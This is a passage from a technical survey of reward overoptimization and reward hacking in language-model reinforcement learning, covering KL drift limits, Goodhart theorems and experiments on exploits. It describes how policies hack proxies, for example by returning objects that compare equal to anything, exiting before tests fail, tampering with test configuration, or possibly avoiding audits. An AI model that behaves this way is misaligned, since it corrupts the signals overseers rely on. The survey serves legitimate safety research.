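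This theorem derives how fast the proxy improves rather than taking that speed as an input. The penalty coefficient is fixed from the start, and the penalty has to be weak while y is still rare, before the proxy has risen much. A rule that relaxes the constraint when the proxy improves quickly does so only after the rise has begun.

Razin and colleagues also prove that rewards change slowly when the proxy gives nearly the same score to all the likely responses. The minimum time for a given gain grows as the inverse cube root of the variance in proxy scores, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time. This result applies to ordinary language models and holds for any reward function, including the negative of the true reward, so low variance delays damage as well as progress. Together, the two theorems are a reason to keep the constraint loose on the kind of plateau where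 the puzzle run began, whereas a relaxing rule would keep it tight. Neither theorem gives any assurance of safety once the plateau ends, because a proxy that ranks an exploit first pulls the policy towards the exploit in the same way.

Their experiments, which used a stronger reward model in place of the true reward, gave mixed results. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several proxies and compared the gains after one pass through the data. Proxies with higher variance produced larger gains in both rewards, with correlations of 0.98 for the proxy and 0.83 for the true reward. This suggests that when the proxy rises quickly early in training, the true reward often rises too. But in a second experiment with four public reward models, the one whose score rose most did not produce the best true reward, because it was inaccurate.

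### When a drift limit fails

Whether extra drift is dangerous depends heavily on how extreme the proxy's errors can be. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of errors above a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that size increases. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that under heavy-tailed error, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no drift and no more true reward than the reference policy. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

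Their construction makes extreme errors slightly more common. Suppose that under the reference policy the error exceeds any number t above 1 with probability 1/t³. Raising the share of responses with errors above 10 from 0.1% to 10% adds about 1.3 points to the average proxy reward and produces a KL divergence of 0.37 nats from the reference policy. Raising the share with errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds about 1.5 points, with a divergence of only 0.013 nats. Every KL limit above zero allows some policies of this kind, so neither a rule that relaxes the limit nor one that tightens it can exclude them all.

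The theorem does not cover how fast the proxy reward rises. It shows that these policies exist, not that training will find them, and Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They still think that a cap on drift, or a controller that aims for a fixed amount of it, would probably leave true reward about where it started. They argue informally, without a proof, that once the proxy reward is large, a policy can raise it further by making its hacks more extreme, and can offset any extra drift by giving up some quality in its other responses.

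A bounded reward, such as passing or failing a set of tests, rules out this failure, though not the exploit in the two-run example. Learned reward models may not have the problem either. Kwa and colleagues examined one such model's scores for 16,000 model-written responses and found no sign of a heavy tail. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats and raised the average reward by only 0.026.

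Kwa and colleagues also show that if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward under the best policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. This is a strong argument for loosening the constraint, but it relies on independence, which they say seems not to hold in practice. They give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true reward but is large only for ordinary responses. The highest proxy scores then all go to ordinary responses, so selecting for high scores does not increase the true reward.

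El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise prove that the tail of the error determines whether pushing a proxy too far is merely useless or actively harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the error to depend on the true reward. They model training as keeping only responses with a proxy score above m, and raising m. If the true reward and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, and a is greater than b, the average true reward of the selected responses approaches

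$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

With a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = 0, the true reward rises by 0.8 for every point of proxy reward, so faster proxy gains mean faster real progress. This is the assumption behind a relaxing rule. In the heavy-tailed example, where large errors go with low true reward, the true reward falls towards zero in proportion to 1/m^(k−1), where k is above 2 and is larger for lighter tails. With k = 3, doubling m cuts the true reward to a quarter, so the true reward falls faster when the proxy rises faster. These results are limits for very high m, and the model has no training steps, but fast proxy gains clearly have opposite meanings in the two cases.

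### Proxy gain per unit of movement

The theory most favourable to relaxing comes from Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. This list of frequencies, η, is a point in space, and a reward function is a direction in that space. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how wrong the proxy is. If the angle is at most θ, their rule is to stop training the first time that

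$$\frac{U(\pi_{i+1}) - U(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R \rVert,$$

where U(π_i) is the average proxy reward of the policy at step i, and ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, counting only directions in which a policy can move.

If the policy moves at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, the proxy gains ‖R‖ cos φ per unit of movement. The proxy's direction can be up to θ from the true reward's, so the policy can be moving at an angle of up to φ + θ to the true reward's direction. The true reward falls if that angle exceeds 90°, which becomes possible when φ > 90° − θ, or equivalently when cos φ < sin θ. With θ = 20°, training can continue while the proxy's gain per unit of movement is at least 34% of its maximum. With θ = 45°, the gain must be at least 71%.

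Here the warning sign is a low gain rather than a high one. The rule doesn't depend on time, but if the policy moves the same distance at every step, the gain per unit of movement is proportional to how fast the proxy is rising. The rule then allows movement while the proxy is rising fast and forbids it when the rise slows, much like a relaxing rule.

The rule's safety depends on θ, its upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. In the two-run example, the policy can only move towards B or away from it, so if B is an exploit, the true reward points in exactly the opposite direction to the proxy. Any bound below 180° therefore assumes that B is not an exploit. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if θ is too small, the policy can do as badly as one trained without the rule.

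Tests of the rule used small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. Without the rule, the true reward ended below its peak in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This loss occurs because the rule stops optimization as soon as any true reward within the bound could fall.

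Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replace the angle with the correlation r between proxy and true reward under the reference policy. They measure drift by χ², the average squared proportional change in how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Let g be the gain in proxy reward over the reference policy. With both rewards in standard deviations, the gain in true reward is at least

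$$r g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

The result assumes that r is known and that the policy only takes actions the reference policy sometimes takes. When r = 0.8 and the proxy gain g is 1, a drift of χ² = 2 means the true reward has risen by at least 0.2. If χ² is 5, the true reward could have fallen by as much as 0.4. The guarantee for a given proxy gain therefore depends on how far the policy has drifted, not on the number of training steps.

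Whether proxy gain per unit of drift is a better signal than proxy speed depends heavily on how drift is measured. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy that favours errors above 1,000 earns far more proxy reward per nat of KL divergence than the one that favours errors above 10. A controller that relaxed its constraint when reward per nat was high would therefore favour the more extreme hack. Measured by χ², that policy's drift is about 1,000, compared with about 10 for the other, so a limit on χ² could exclude a policy that a KL limit allows.

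## Overoptimization curves from experiments that measure true reward

Researchers can find out when proxy and true reward diverge in practice only if they keep measuring true reward as the proxy rises, which would normally take an enormous number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people. Their curves are still the usual starting point for the subject, and on some assumptions they support a relaxing rule.

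### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then used each smaller model as the proxy reward to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. Because the 6-billion-parameter model could score any response, they could track both rewards throughout training.

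The experiments also used best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the policy. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the response selected from 10 was "A sponge", with a true reward of 0.48. The response selected from 100 was about a tornado. Its proxy reward was almost four times as high, but its true reward was −0.34. With 30,000 responses, the selected answer was a pothole, and the true reward rose to 0.55. True reward is erratic on single prompts as n grows, but its average over many prompts rose smoothly, peaked and fell.

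Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in true reward closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is not the penalty coefficient of earlier sections. The constant α sets the size of the early gains, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors erode them. Larger proxies had a smaller β but nearly the same α. For best-of-n, the formula was d(α − βd). Gao and colleagues chose that form from data with n up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully with n up to 60,000.

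To find the peak under reinforcement learning, set the derivative of R to zero:

$$\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d^* = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*.$$

With α = 1 and β = 0.3, the true reward peaks at about 3.1, where d* ≈ 10.3, or about 106 nats of drift. The peak's position is very sensitive to β. It moves to 41 nats at β = 0.35 and to 403 nats at β = 0.25. Setting a good drift limit would be hard without having measured β for a similar proxy.

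The curve has the same shape in every case. If x is the distance as a fraction of the best distance, d*, the true reward is x(1 − ln x) times its peak value. At half the best distance, the policy has 85% of the peak gain. At twice the best distance it has 61%, and at 2.7 times the gain is zero. Drift is the square of distance, so a drift limit four times too strict reduces the possible gain by 15%, and one four times too loose reduces it by 39%. For this kind of gradual overoptimization, a limit that is too strict reduces the gain less than one that is too loose by the same factor.

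### Proxy speed on a smooth curve

Gao and colleagues found that the proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, although no formula fitted it well. We would expect this while the policy is still close to the reference policy, because a small change in the policy raises the reward in proportion to the size of the change and the KL divergence in proportion to its square.

Suppose the proxy reward is cd, for some constant c, and drift grows by k nats at every step. After t steps, d is √(kt), so the proxy speed is

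$$v = \frac{c\sqrt{k}}{2\sqrt{t}} = \frac{ck}{2d}.$$

The proxy improves fastest at the start, then slows. If the policy in the example drifts by 0.1 nats per step, its true reward peaks around step 1,060, when the proxy speed is about a third of its value at step 100 and a tenth of its value at step 10. A relaxing rule would therefore loosen the constraint early, while true reward is climbing, and tighten it towards the peak. A tightening rule would tighten the constraint early and loosen it just as further drift became harmful. If all overoptimization followed this pattern, the relaxing rule would be better.

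The argument depends on drift growing steadily, but in Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, drift grew approximately with the square of the number of steps. Distance then grows at a constant rate, and so does the proxy reward. The true reward peaks and then falls with no change in how fast the proxy reward grows, so a rule that had loosened the constraint at the start would keep it loose long after the peak.

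The table compares three growth patterns, assuming the same curve for true reward and a proxy reward proportional to d.

| Drift grows in proportion to | Proxy speed at the peak of true reward, relative to its value a tenth of the way there | True reward lost if training runs for twice as many steps as it took to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|
| steps | 0.32 | 8% |
| steps to the power 1.5 | 0.56 | 19% |
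| steps squared | 1.00 | 39% |

Proxy speed is thus least informative when running too long does the most damage.

Steady growth may still be realistic for runs with a penalty. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Llama and Qwen models for 600 steps with a KL penalty. When both the policy and its proxy were Llama models, drift had reached 4 nats by step 20, and the policies ended at 179 or 261 nats, depending on the proxy. Quadratic growth to either figure would have given less than 0.3 nats at step 20, and steady growth would have given 6 to 9, so growth in these runs was much closer to steady. The penalty is probably part of the reason, since drift also levelled off in Gao and colleagues' experiments when the penalty was high.

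Even with steady growth, the controller works only if the target speed is right. Suppose the designer sets the target to the speed at which true reward peaked in an earlier run, then changes the learning rate so that the policy drifts twice as fast per step. Because v = ck/(2d), the speed falls to the target only at twice the best distance, after the policy has lost 39% of its peak gain. A limit on drift would not have this problem. On these smooth curves, proxy speed is useful only as an indirect measure of drift, which the training code can estimate directly.

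The relation between proxy reward and distance also complicates the toy model of the feedback loop, which assumed a constant reward per nat. If proxy reward is cd, the reward per nat is c/(2d), which starts very high and then declines. With c = 1, it is 1 at a quarter of a nat, 0.5 at one nat and 0.05 at 100 nats. A relaxing rule with the earlier settings (a gain of 50 and a step that closes 2% of the gap) would have no stable response below a quarter of a nat, and would amplify disturbances by only about 5% at 100 nats. The rule would have its greatest effect at the very start, when the estimate of proxy speed is based on the fewest batches. A designer who wants such a rule should at least cap the limit it can set.

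Nimmaturi, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Scaling Laws for Efficient GRPO Training of Large Reasoning Models*, trained four Llama and Qwen models with GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt. Reward for all four models rose slowly, then rapidly, then levelled off. As on the plateaus discussed earlier, a relaxing rule would have kept the constraint tight through the slow phase.

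*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) likewise fits an S-shaped curve to the pass rate on held-out problems, but plots it against the logarithm of compute. A curve that is S-shaped on a logarithmic scale can still be steepest at the start on a linear one, so the S-shape alone does not determine when a speed-based controller would react. A logistic curve is steepest at the start on a linear scale whenever its steepness parameter is 1 or less. At a steepness of 2, the gain per unit of compute peaks at 58% of the compute needed to reach the midpoint.

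### What the penalty changed

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments with no KL penalty. When they added one and varied its strength, the true reward depended only on how far the policy had drifted. A stricter penalty made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much like stopping the run early. At a given drift, the penalized runs had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalized runs, but no measurable improvement in true reward. They cautioned that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training algorithm's hyperparameters.

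If the result is general, no controller of this kind can do better than the highest point of the curve. Two runs that reach the same drift would have the same true reward, whether the constraint was loose early and tight later or the reverse. This would remove one worry about relaxing rules, that the policy may keep bad behavior it learned while the constraint was loose. It would also remove most of the reason to use such a controller, because a designer could save checkpoints, measure the true reward of each and keep the best.

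The form of the constraint may still matter. Gao and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimization), which also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version. They note that this limit slows drift from the reference policy and seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, though they did not know why.

Many developers have since dropped the penalty for some tasks. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models trained without it when rewards came from fixed rules, because the penalty slows training and may not improve performance. The paper also warns that omitting the penalty risks reward hacking when a learned model or an AI judge provides the reward.

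The newer runs by Wang, Du and colleagues are more favorable to the penalty. True reward ended 0.067 standard deviations below its peak with a penalty coefficient of 0.001, and at most 0.007 below with coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05. These were single runs and the differences are small, but the results fit the early-stopping account, since a strict enough penalty would keep the policy from reaching the part of the curve where true reward falls.

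### Later curves

True reward can rise and then fall even without a separate reward model. Methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) train the policy directly on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. A penalty coefficient still controls how far the policy can drift. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven penalty coefficients. Their measure of true reward was a model's win rate in comparisons judged by GPT-4.

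As the allowed drift increased, the win rate typically rose and then fell. The largest model trained with IPO was the exception, showing little or no overoptimization. Runs with a weak penalty often did best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse as drift continued. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data are stronger evidence for a peak than for the logarithm in the formula.

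These methods give a speed-based controller little useful signal. The closest thing to a proxy reward is the one implied by the policy's own probabilities, and Rafailov and colleagues found that its accuracy in ranking pairs of responses had almost no relation to the policy's quality at a given model size. The training loss was no better at predicting quality. They argue that many different policies fit a finite set of comparisons equally well, including some that favour responses unlike any in the data.

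Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply something missing from the 2022 formula, the relation between the amount of preference data and the drift that it can support. For a policy that learns from M comparisons and may drift by K nats, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward across responses and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof assumes that true rewards are normally distributed. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the second term is 8.7 nats and the gain is at most 4.2 standard deviations. Further drift cannot raise this ceiling, and doubling the data extends the useful drift by only about 0.7 nats.

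In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Increasing the number of comparisons M in the data from 600 to 300,000 raised the peak true reward roughly in proportion to √log M. This fit explained 95% to 99% of the variation, even when added noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fit about as well.

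This is much better than treating the peak as an unexplained constant, because it suggests that designers can use the size of the preference dataset to partly predict, before a run begins, where extra drift stops helping. But Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n and a way of reweighting sampled responses to imitate an ideal KL-penalized policy, and did not train policies. Gao and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning uses far more drift than best-of-n for the same gain, so 8.7 nats is not a sensible limit for a training run. The fraction p is also a theoretical quantity that nobody has measured.

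In a recent replication with reinforcement learning, Wang, Du and colleagues used the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the true reward. In one run with a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, the true reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the proxy kept rising. At step 50, 7% of the proxy's gain since the start had no matching gain in true reward, and by step 600 this share had grown to 39%. Across the four combinations of policy and proxy, the average final share was between 41% and 66%.

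When true reward goes flat, a controller gets much less warning than these totals suggest. At step 600 of that run, the total gain in true reward was still 61% of the total proxy gain, although almost none of the proxy gain since step 370 was matched by a gain in true reward. An audit that compared the policy with the reference policy would have found a ratio of 0.61, which looks healthy, whereas one that compared it with the policy audited at step 370 would have found a ratio near zero. The ratio test proposed earlier avoids this mistake because it uses only the gain since the last audit.

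In other runs, true reward clearly falls. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories using online DPO, in which an AI judge repeatedly chooses between two new responses from the current policy. They measured true reward as an Elo rating, calculated from pairwise comparisons by a separate 32-billion-parameter judge. With one 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before deciding, the policy's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. With that kind of judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies of two sizes peaked at almost the same drift.

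Weaker constraints helped in a further test by Raychev and colleagues, where cutting the penalty coefficient from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the best rating from 357 to 1,122. The estimated drift at the best rating was only 0.06 nats with the strictest penalty and 0.89 nats with the loosest, so these policies may all have been on the rising part of the curve. The result supports starting with a loose enough constraint, but it provides little evidence about whether to change the constraint in response to how fast the proxy improves.

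However, a small drift is not always safe. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracks a model as it trains on legal reasoning, and uses accuracy on 84 held-out questions as one measure of true reward.

| Step | Drift (nats) | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33% |

The proxy rose about 30 times as fast between steps 30 and 45 as in the previous 15 steps, while accuracy fell by 11 percentage points. A relaxing rule would have loosened the constraint during that jump, and any ordinary drift limit would have been too loose to have any effect. Each accuracy figure comes from 84 questions and is uncertain by about 5 points, and the proxy rewards come from single batches. But accuracy kept falling. On a larger set of 320 questions, the final model missed 141 that it had previously answered correctly and got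 only 4 right that it had previously missed.

### Limits of a model-based true reward

All the experiments in this section except the legal one used a model's judgment as the true reward. This makes it possible to measure thousands of responses, but the large model is also a proxy for what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the mismatch between labels and human intentions. When both models overrate the same behaviour, both curves show an improvement, so the measured gap between them is likely to be too small.

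Shared blind spots are plausible because the proxies often learn from the large model's own labels. In the story-writing experiments, all the judges also came from the same Qwen3 family. Policies trained with judges that answered without reasoning usually got higher ratings than policies trained with judges that reasoned first. When Raychev and colleagues checked this with a different, larger Qwen3 model, the higher-rated policies won only 42 of 80 comparisons, too few to confirm an advantage. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best-rated checkpoint of one of these policies began with the same line. A reader of many of these stories would probably have noticed a problem that a judge comparing two at a time missed.

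An average can also hide a serious failure on questions that are rare in the test set. In experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues, true reward on the main test set only levelled off, but the trained models failed when asked simple factual questions. For Llama policies trained with a Llama proxy, the share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2% because the policies deflected 98% of the questions, typically by explaining how to look up the answer. Policies trained with a Qwen proxy instead made up details about nonexistent studies, laws or towns in at least 97% of tests.

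Smooth curves from weak models may not predict how stronger ones behave. Gao and colleagues did not expect their GPT-3 models to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that their formulas might break down once models could. Wang, Du and colleagues looked for a mild form of this manipulation by auditing responses whose scores from two proxies differed by more than a threshold. They found 3.7% more responses just below the threshold than a smooth distribution would predict, compared with 0.1% under random audits, though the difference could be due to chance. If policies do learn to avoid audits, a true reward measured only on audited responses could become less reliable as training continues.

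## How proxy reward moves when a model finds an exploit

The smooth curves in the last section average over many small errors in the proxy. A model can also find a single exploit that earns reward by itself, and within a few dozen training steps it may use that exploit in most of its responses. Some exploits probably make the proxy reward rise faster, but others barely move the curve or even flatten it, so a controller that watches only for faster improvement would miss them. The evidence is mostly indirect, because the main experiments with known exploits measured when each exploit took hold and how far it spread, but did not compare how fast the proxy reward was rising before and after the exploit took hold.

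### A judge with a planted bias

The most controlled evidence comes from the experiment in which Wang, Hao and colleagues planted biases in an AI judge. One copy of the judge scored each response against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. Another copy checked only whether the response had a particular feature. The proxy reward was

$$r_{\text{proxy}} = r_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b,$$

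where r_clean is the rubric score, between 0 and 1, and b is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The bonus α was 0.5 in the main experiments. The rubric score stands in for the true reward. When two of the researchers graded responses from 24 training steps by hand, their scores differed from it by 0.095 on average.

The policy was Qwen3-4B, and the planted features were certain favoured words, a warm closing phrase, praise of the response itself, and a rigid three-part format. Wang, Hao and colleagues tried each on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. Two of the eight runs, the warm closing on VerInstruct and the three-part format on HealthBench, never led to hacking, probably because the policy rarely produced those features by chance and training had little to reinforce.

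To date the onset in the other six, they used two measurements, each averaged over five steps. The first was the average gap between proxy and clean reward, with thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12. Because each bonus is worth 0.5, these thresholds correspond to 16%, 20% and 24% of all responses earning it. The second was the share of top-scoring responses that had the feature, with thresholds from 15% to 30%. For each of the 12 combinations of thresholds, they found the earliest step at which both measurements reached their thresholds. They took the most common result as the onset.

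| Dataset | Planted feature | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Early odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Favoured words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Favoured words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

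The last column helps explain the timing. It shows the ratio of the odds that a good response had the feature to the odds that a poor one did, over the first 60 steps. A ratio near 1 means the feature was about as common in good responses as in poor ones, so training that reinforced good responses also reinforced many that had the feature. Self-praise was more common in poor responses, which delayed it for hundreds of steps.

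This pattern is difficult for a controller that relies on how fast proxy reward is rising. The exploits that mix easily with good work appear early, when legitimate learning is usually fast too and a rapid rise is least suspicious. The self-praise exploits appeared after step 450, when a rapid rise would stand out more.

### Fast and slow exploits

Wang, Hao and colleagues write that after onset the proxy reward "continues to climb" while the clean reward falls or levels off. They add that the proxy's growth after onset differed a lot between runs, but they don't give its speed. Their figures for how two exploits spread allow a rough estimate. If a share s of responses earns a bonus of α, the bonus adds αs to the average proxy reward, so the exploit's contribution to proxy speed is α times the rate at which s rises.

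| Exploit | Bonus α | Rise in use | Steps taken | Proxy reward added per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured words, HealthBench | 0.3 | 20% to 60% | 29 | 0.0041 |
| Favoured words, HealthBench | 0.5 | 20% to 60% | 18 | 0.0111 |
| Favoured words, HealthBench | 1.0 | 20% to 60% | 20 | 0.0200 |
| Three-part format, VerInstruct | 0.3 | 20% to 30% | 140 | 0.0002 |
| Three-part format, VerInstruct | 0.5 | 20% to 30% | 140 | 0.0004 |
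| Three-part format, VerInstruct | 1.0 | 20% to 30% | 143 | 0.0007 |

The last column assumes that use rose as fast among all responses as among the top-scoring ones, where it was measured. With the standard bonus, the favoured words added reward about 30 times as fast as the format did. In the earlier noise example, the smoothed reward varied randomly by about 0.001 per step, so the gain from the favoured words would have been obvious, but not the gain from the format, which would have been too small to detect.

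The difference seems to come from how hard the feature is to produce. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to include each feature, it managed the three-part format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 barely sped up the format's spread. The favoured words spread somewhat faster with the larger bonus, but their contribution to proxy speed became almost five times as large. Proxy speed therefore depends on how much reward an exploit adds as well as on how quickly it is spreading.

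The bonus is also only part of the proxy reward, so the total speeds up at onset only if the exploit adds more speed than the clean reward loses. Suppose the clean reward was rising by 0.001 per step and stopped rising at onset. Total proxy speed would then jump from 0.001 to about 0.011 with the favoured words, but drop to about 0.0004 with the format. A tightening rule would respond strongly to the favoured words but miss the format, and a relaxing rule would do its harm with the favoured words.

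The slow exploit lowered scores on IFBench, a test of instruction following, as much as the faster one did. A model trained on VerInstruct without any planted bias scored 33.3. The models that learned the favoured words and the three-part format both scored 27.3, below the 31.7 that Qwen3-4B scored before training. These are single runs, but they give no reason to think that an exploit too slow to affect the reward curve is safe to ignore.

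A model can also get better at the real task while it hacks the proxy. The model that learned the favoured words on HealthBench scored 44.4 on the medical test, up from 42.8 at the start but below the 47.4 it could have reached with a clean judge. Some of the proxy's rise in that run presumably reflected this improvement.

The idea that exploits can appear abruptly predates this work. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies for simulated tasks such as traffic control and found that true reward sometimes dropped sharply once the policy passed a certain level of capability. They called these drops phase transitions. But a sharp drop in true reward between a smaller network and a larger one doesn't show that proxy reward rises sharply within a single training run.

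### Where onset falls on the curve

Whether proxy speed is high at onset depends partly on how onset is defined. With the standard bonus, the favoured words on HealthBench spread about as fast as the exploit in the earlier smoothing example, which followed an S-shaped curve. If they followed the same curve, their spread would have been fastest at 50%, around step 107, which is 16 steps after the onset at step 91.

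Deng and colleagues place the onset when half of the sampled responses are hacks, which is exactly where the exploit spreads fastest on the same S-shaped curve. Beigi and colleagues require a hack rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations, and the curve reaches 25% about 11 steps before its steepest point. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) counts a model as hacking when exploits outnumber correct responses. Its untrained model solved roughly 12% of problems, so a hack rate of 13% could be enough if the model had not become better at solving them.

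A speed alarm could thus look early under one definition of onset and late under another, even in the same run. In the monitoring paper, hacking began earlier in some runs than in others, and each run lasted long enough for the behaviour to settle. Comparisons of proxy speed between experiments should align runs by the share of responses that use the exploit, not by the reported onset.

### Exploits that replace correct answers

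In the planted-bias experiment, a response could earn the bonus on top of a good rubric score. With coding rewards, a program that cheats often earns the same as one that works, so the reward curve can look the same with or without an exploit.

Deng and colleagues gave 0.5 points if a program compiled and another 3 if it passed either the real tests or a weaker check with a loophole. In one version, the prompt mentioned a function that would run the tests but did not supply it, so the model could write its own and make it pass anything. In the other, the weaker check used only the examples in the prompt, so the model could hard-code their answers. If every program compiles and every hack succeeds, the average reward is

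$$0.5 + 3\,(c + h),$$

where c is the share of correct programs and h is the share of hacks. Suppose 40% of programs are correct, 10% are hacks and the rest fail. The table shows two ways for hacking to reach the 50% threshold.

| | Correct | Hacks | Failures | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | 10% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Hacks replace failures | 40% | 50% | 10% | 3.2 |
| Hacks replace correct programs | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2.0 |

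The proxy reward rises steeply if hacks replace failures, although the model solves as many problems as before. If hacks replace correct programs, the model loses its ability to solve the problems and the proxy reward does not change. The proxy reward therefore rises faster in the less harmful case.

Training does not directly favor a hack over a correct program that earns the same reward, but hacks can still replace correct programs through generalization. A hack that succeeds on a hard problem, where correct programs are rare, can make the model more likely to hack an easy one. Deng and colleagues built this effect into their simulator, which estimates how much reinforcing a hack on each problem raises the chance of hacking on all the others. The frequency of shortcuts alone did not determine which problems had the strongest influence. In the hard-coding version, blatant hard-coding took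 over even though it was rare before training, when wrong programs that happened to pass the visible examples were fairly common.

The order of the problems can also hide an exploit. Hacking tended to take hold sooner when easy problems came first, and Deng and colleagues suggest that the hard problems then come together late in training, when few correct programs compete with the hacks. In such a run, the honest pass rate should fall as the problems get harder. If hacks make up the difference, the reward stays level, and an engineer who isn't expecting a decline will see nothing unusual in the curve.

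The onset also varies with the random seed. Deng and colleagues trained ten runs of each of eight recipes, changing only the seed, then repeatedly split each set of ten into two groups of five. The two groups' median onsets differed by 24% on average, and by 45% when the most hackable problems came last. Sampling more responses per problem tended to make the onset earlier, probably because a larger sample is more likely to include a rare hack that training can then reinforce.

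They recorded the rewards and the number of hacks at each of more than 75,000 training steps, but they did not analyse how fast the reward was rising at the onset of hacking. They plan to release the data, which would test proxy speed much better than any evidence so far because it covers 325 runs with known hacks, many of them repeats of the same recipe.

### Damage before the onset

Beigi and colleagues measured proxy and true reward in a run where hacks replaced correct answers. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems. The proxy reward was the fraction of tests passed in an incomplete test suite, and the true reward came from a complete one. A program could exploit three known flaws in the incomplete suite by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, exiting before a test could fail, or tampering with the file that configures the tests.

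The proxy pass rate reached 86%. The true pass rate peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%, while hacks rose to about 65% of responses. The paper reports these levels but not how fast the proxy pass rate increased.

For the probe mentioned earlier, which forecast hacking, the researchers showed each saved checkpoint the same set of cheating programs and asked it whether each program solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it and, if so, how it got past them. AI judges rated the answers from 0 to 5, and the combined probe score was the share of programs on which the checkpoint scored at least 4 on all three questions.

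| Approximate step | What changed |
|---|---|
| 27 | The model became better at judging whether a program was correct |
| 47 | It became better at predicting what the tests would accept |
| 100 | The true pass rate peaked |
| 103 | It became better at explaining how a program could cheat |
| 124 | The combined probe score passed 35% |
| 164 | The hack rate stayed above 25% |

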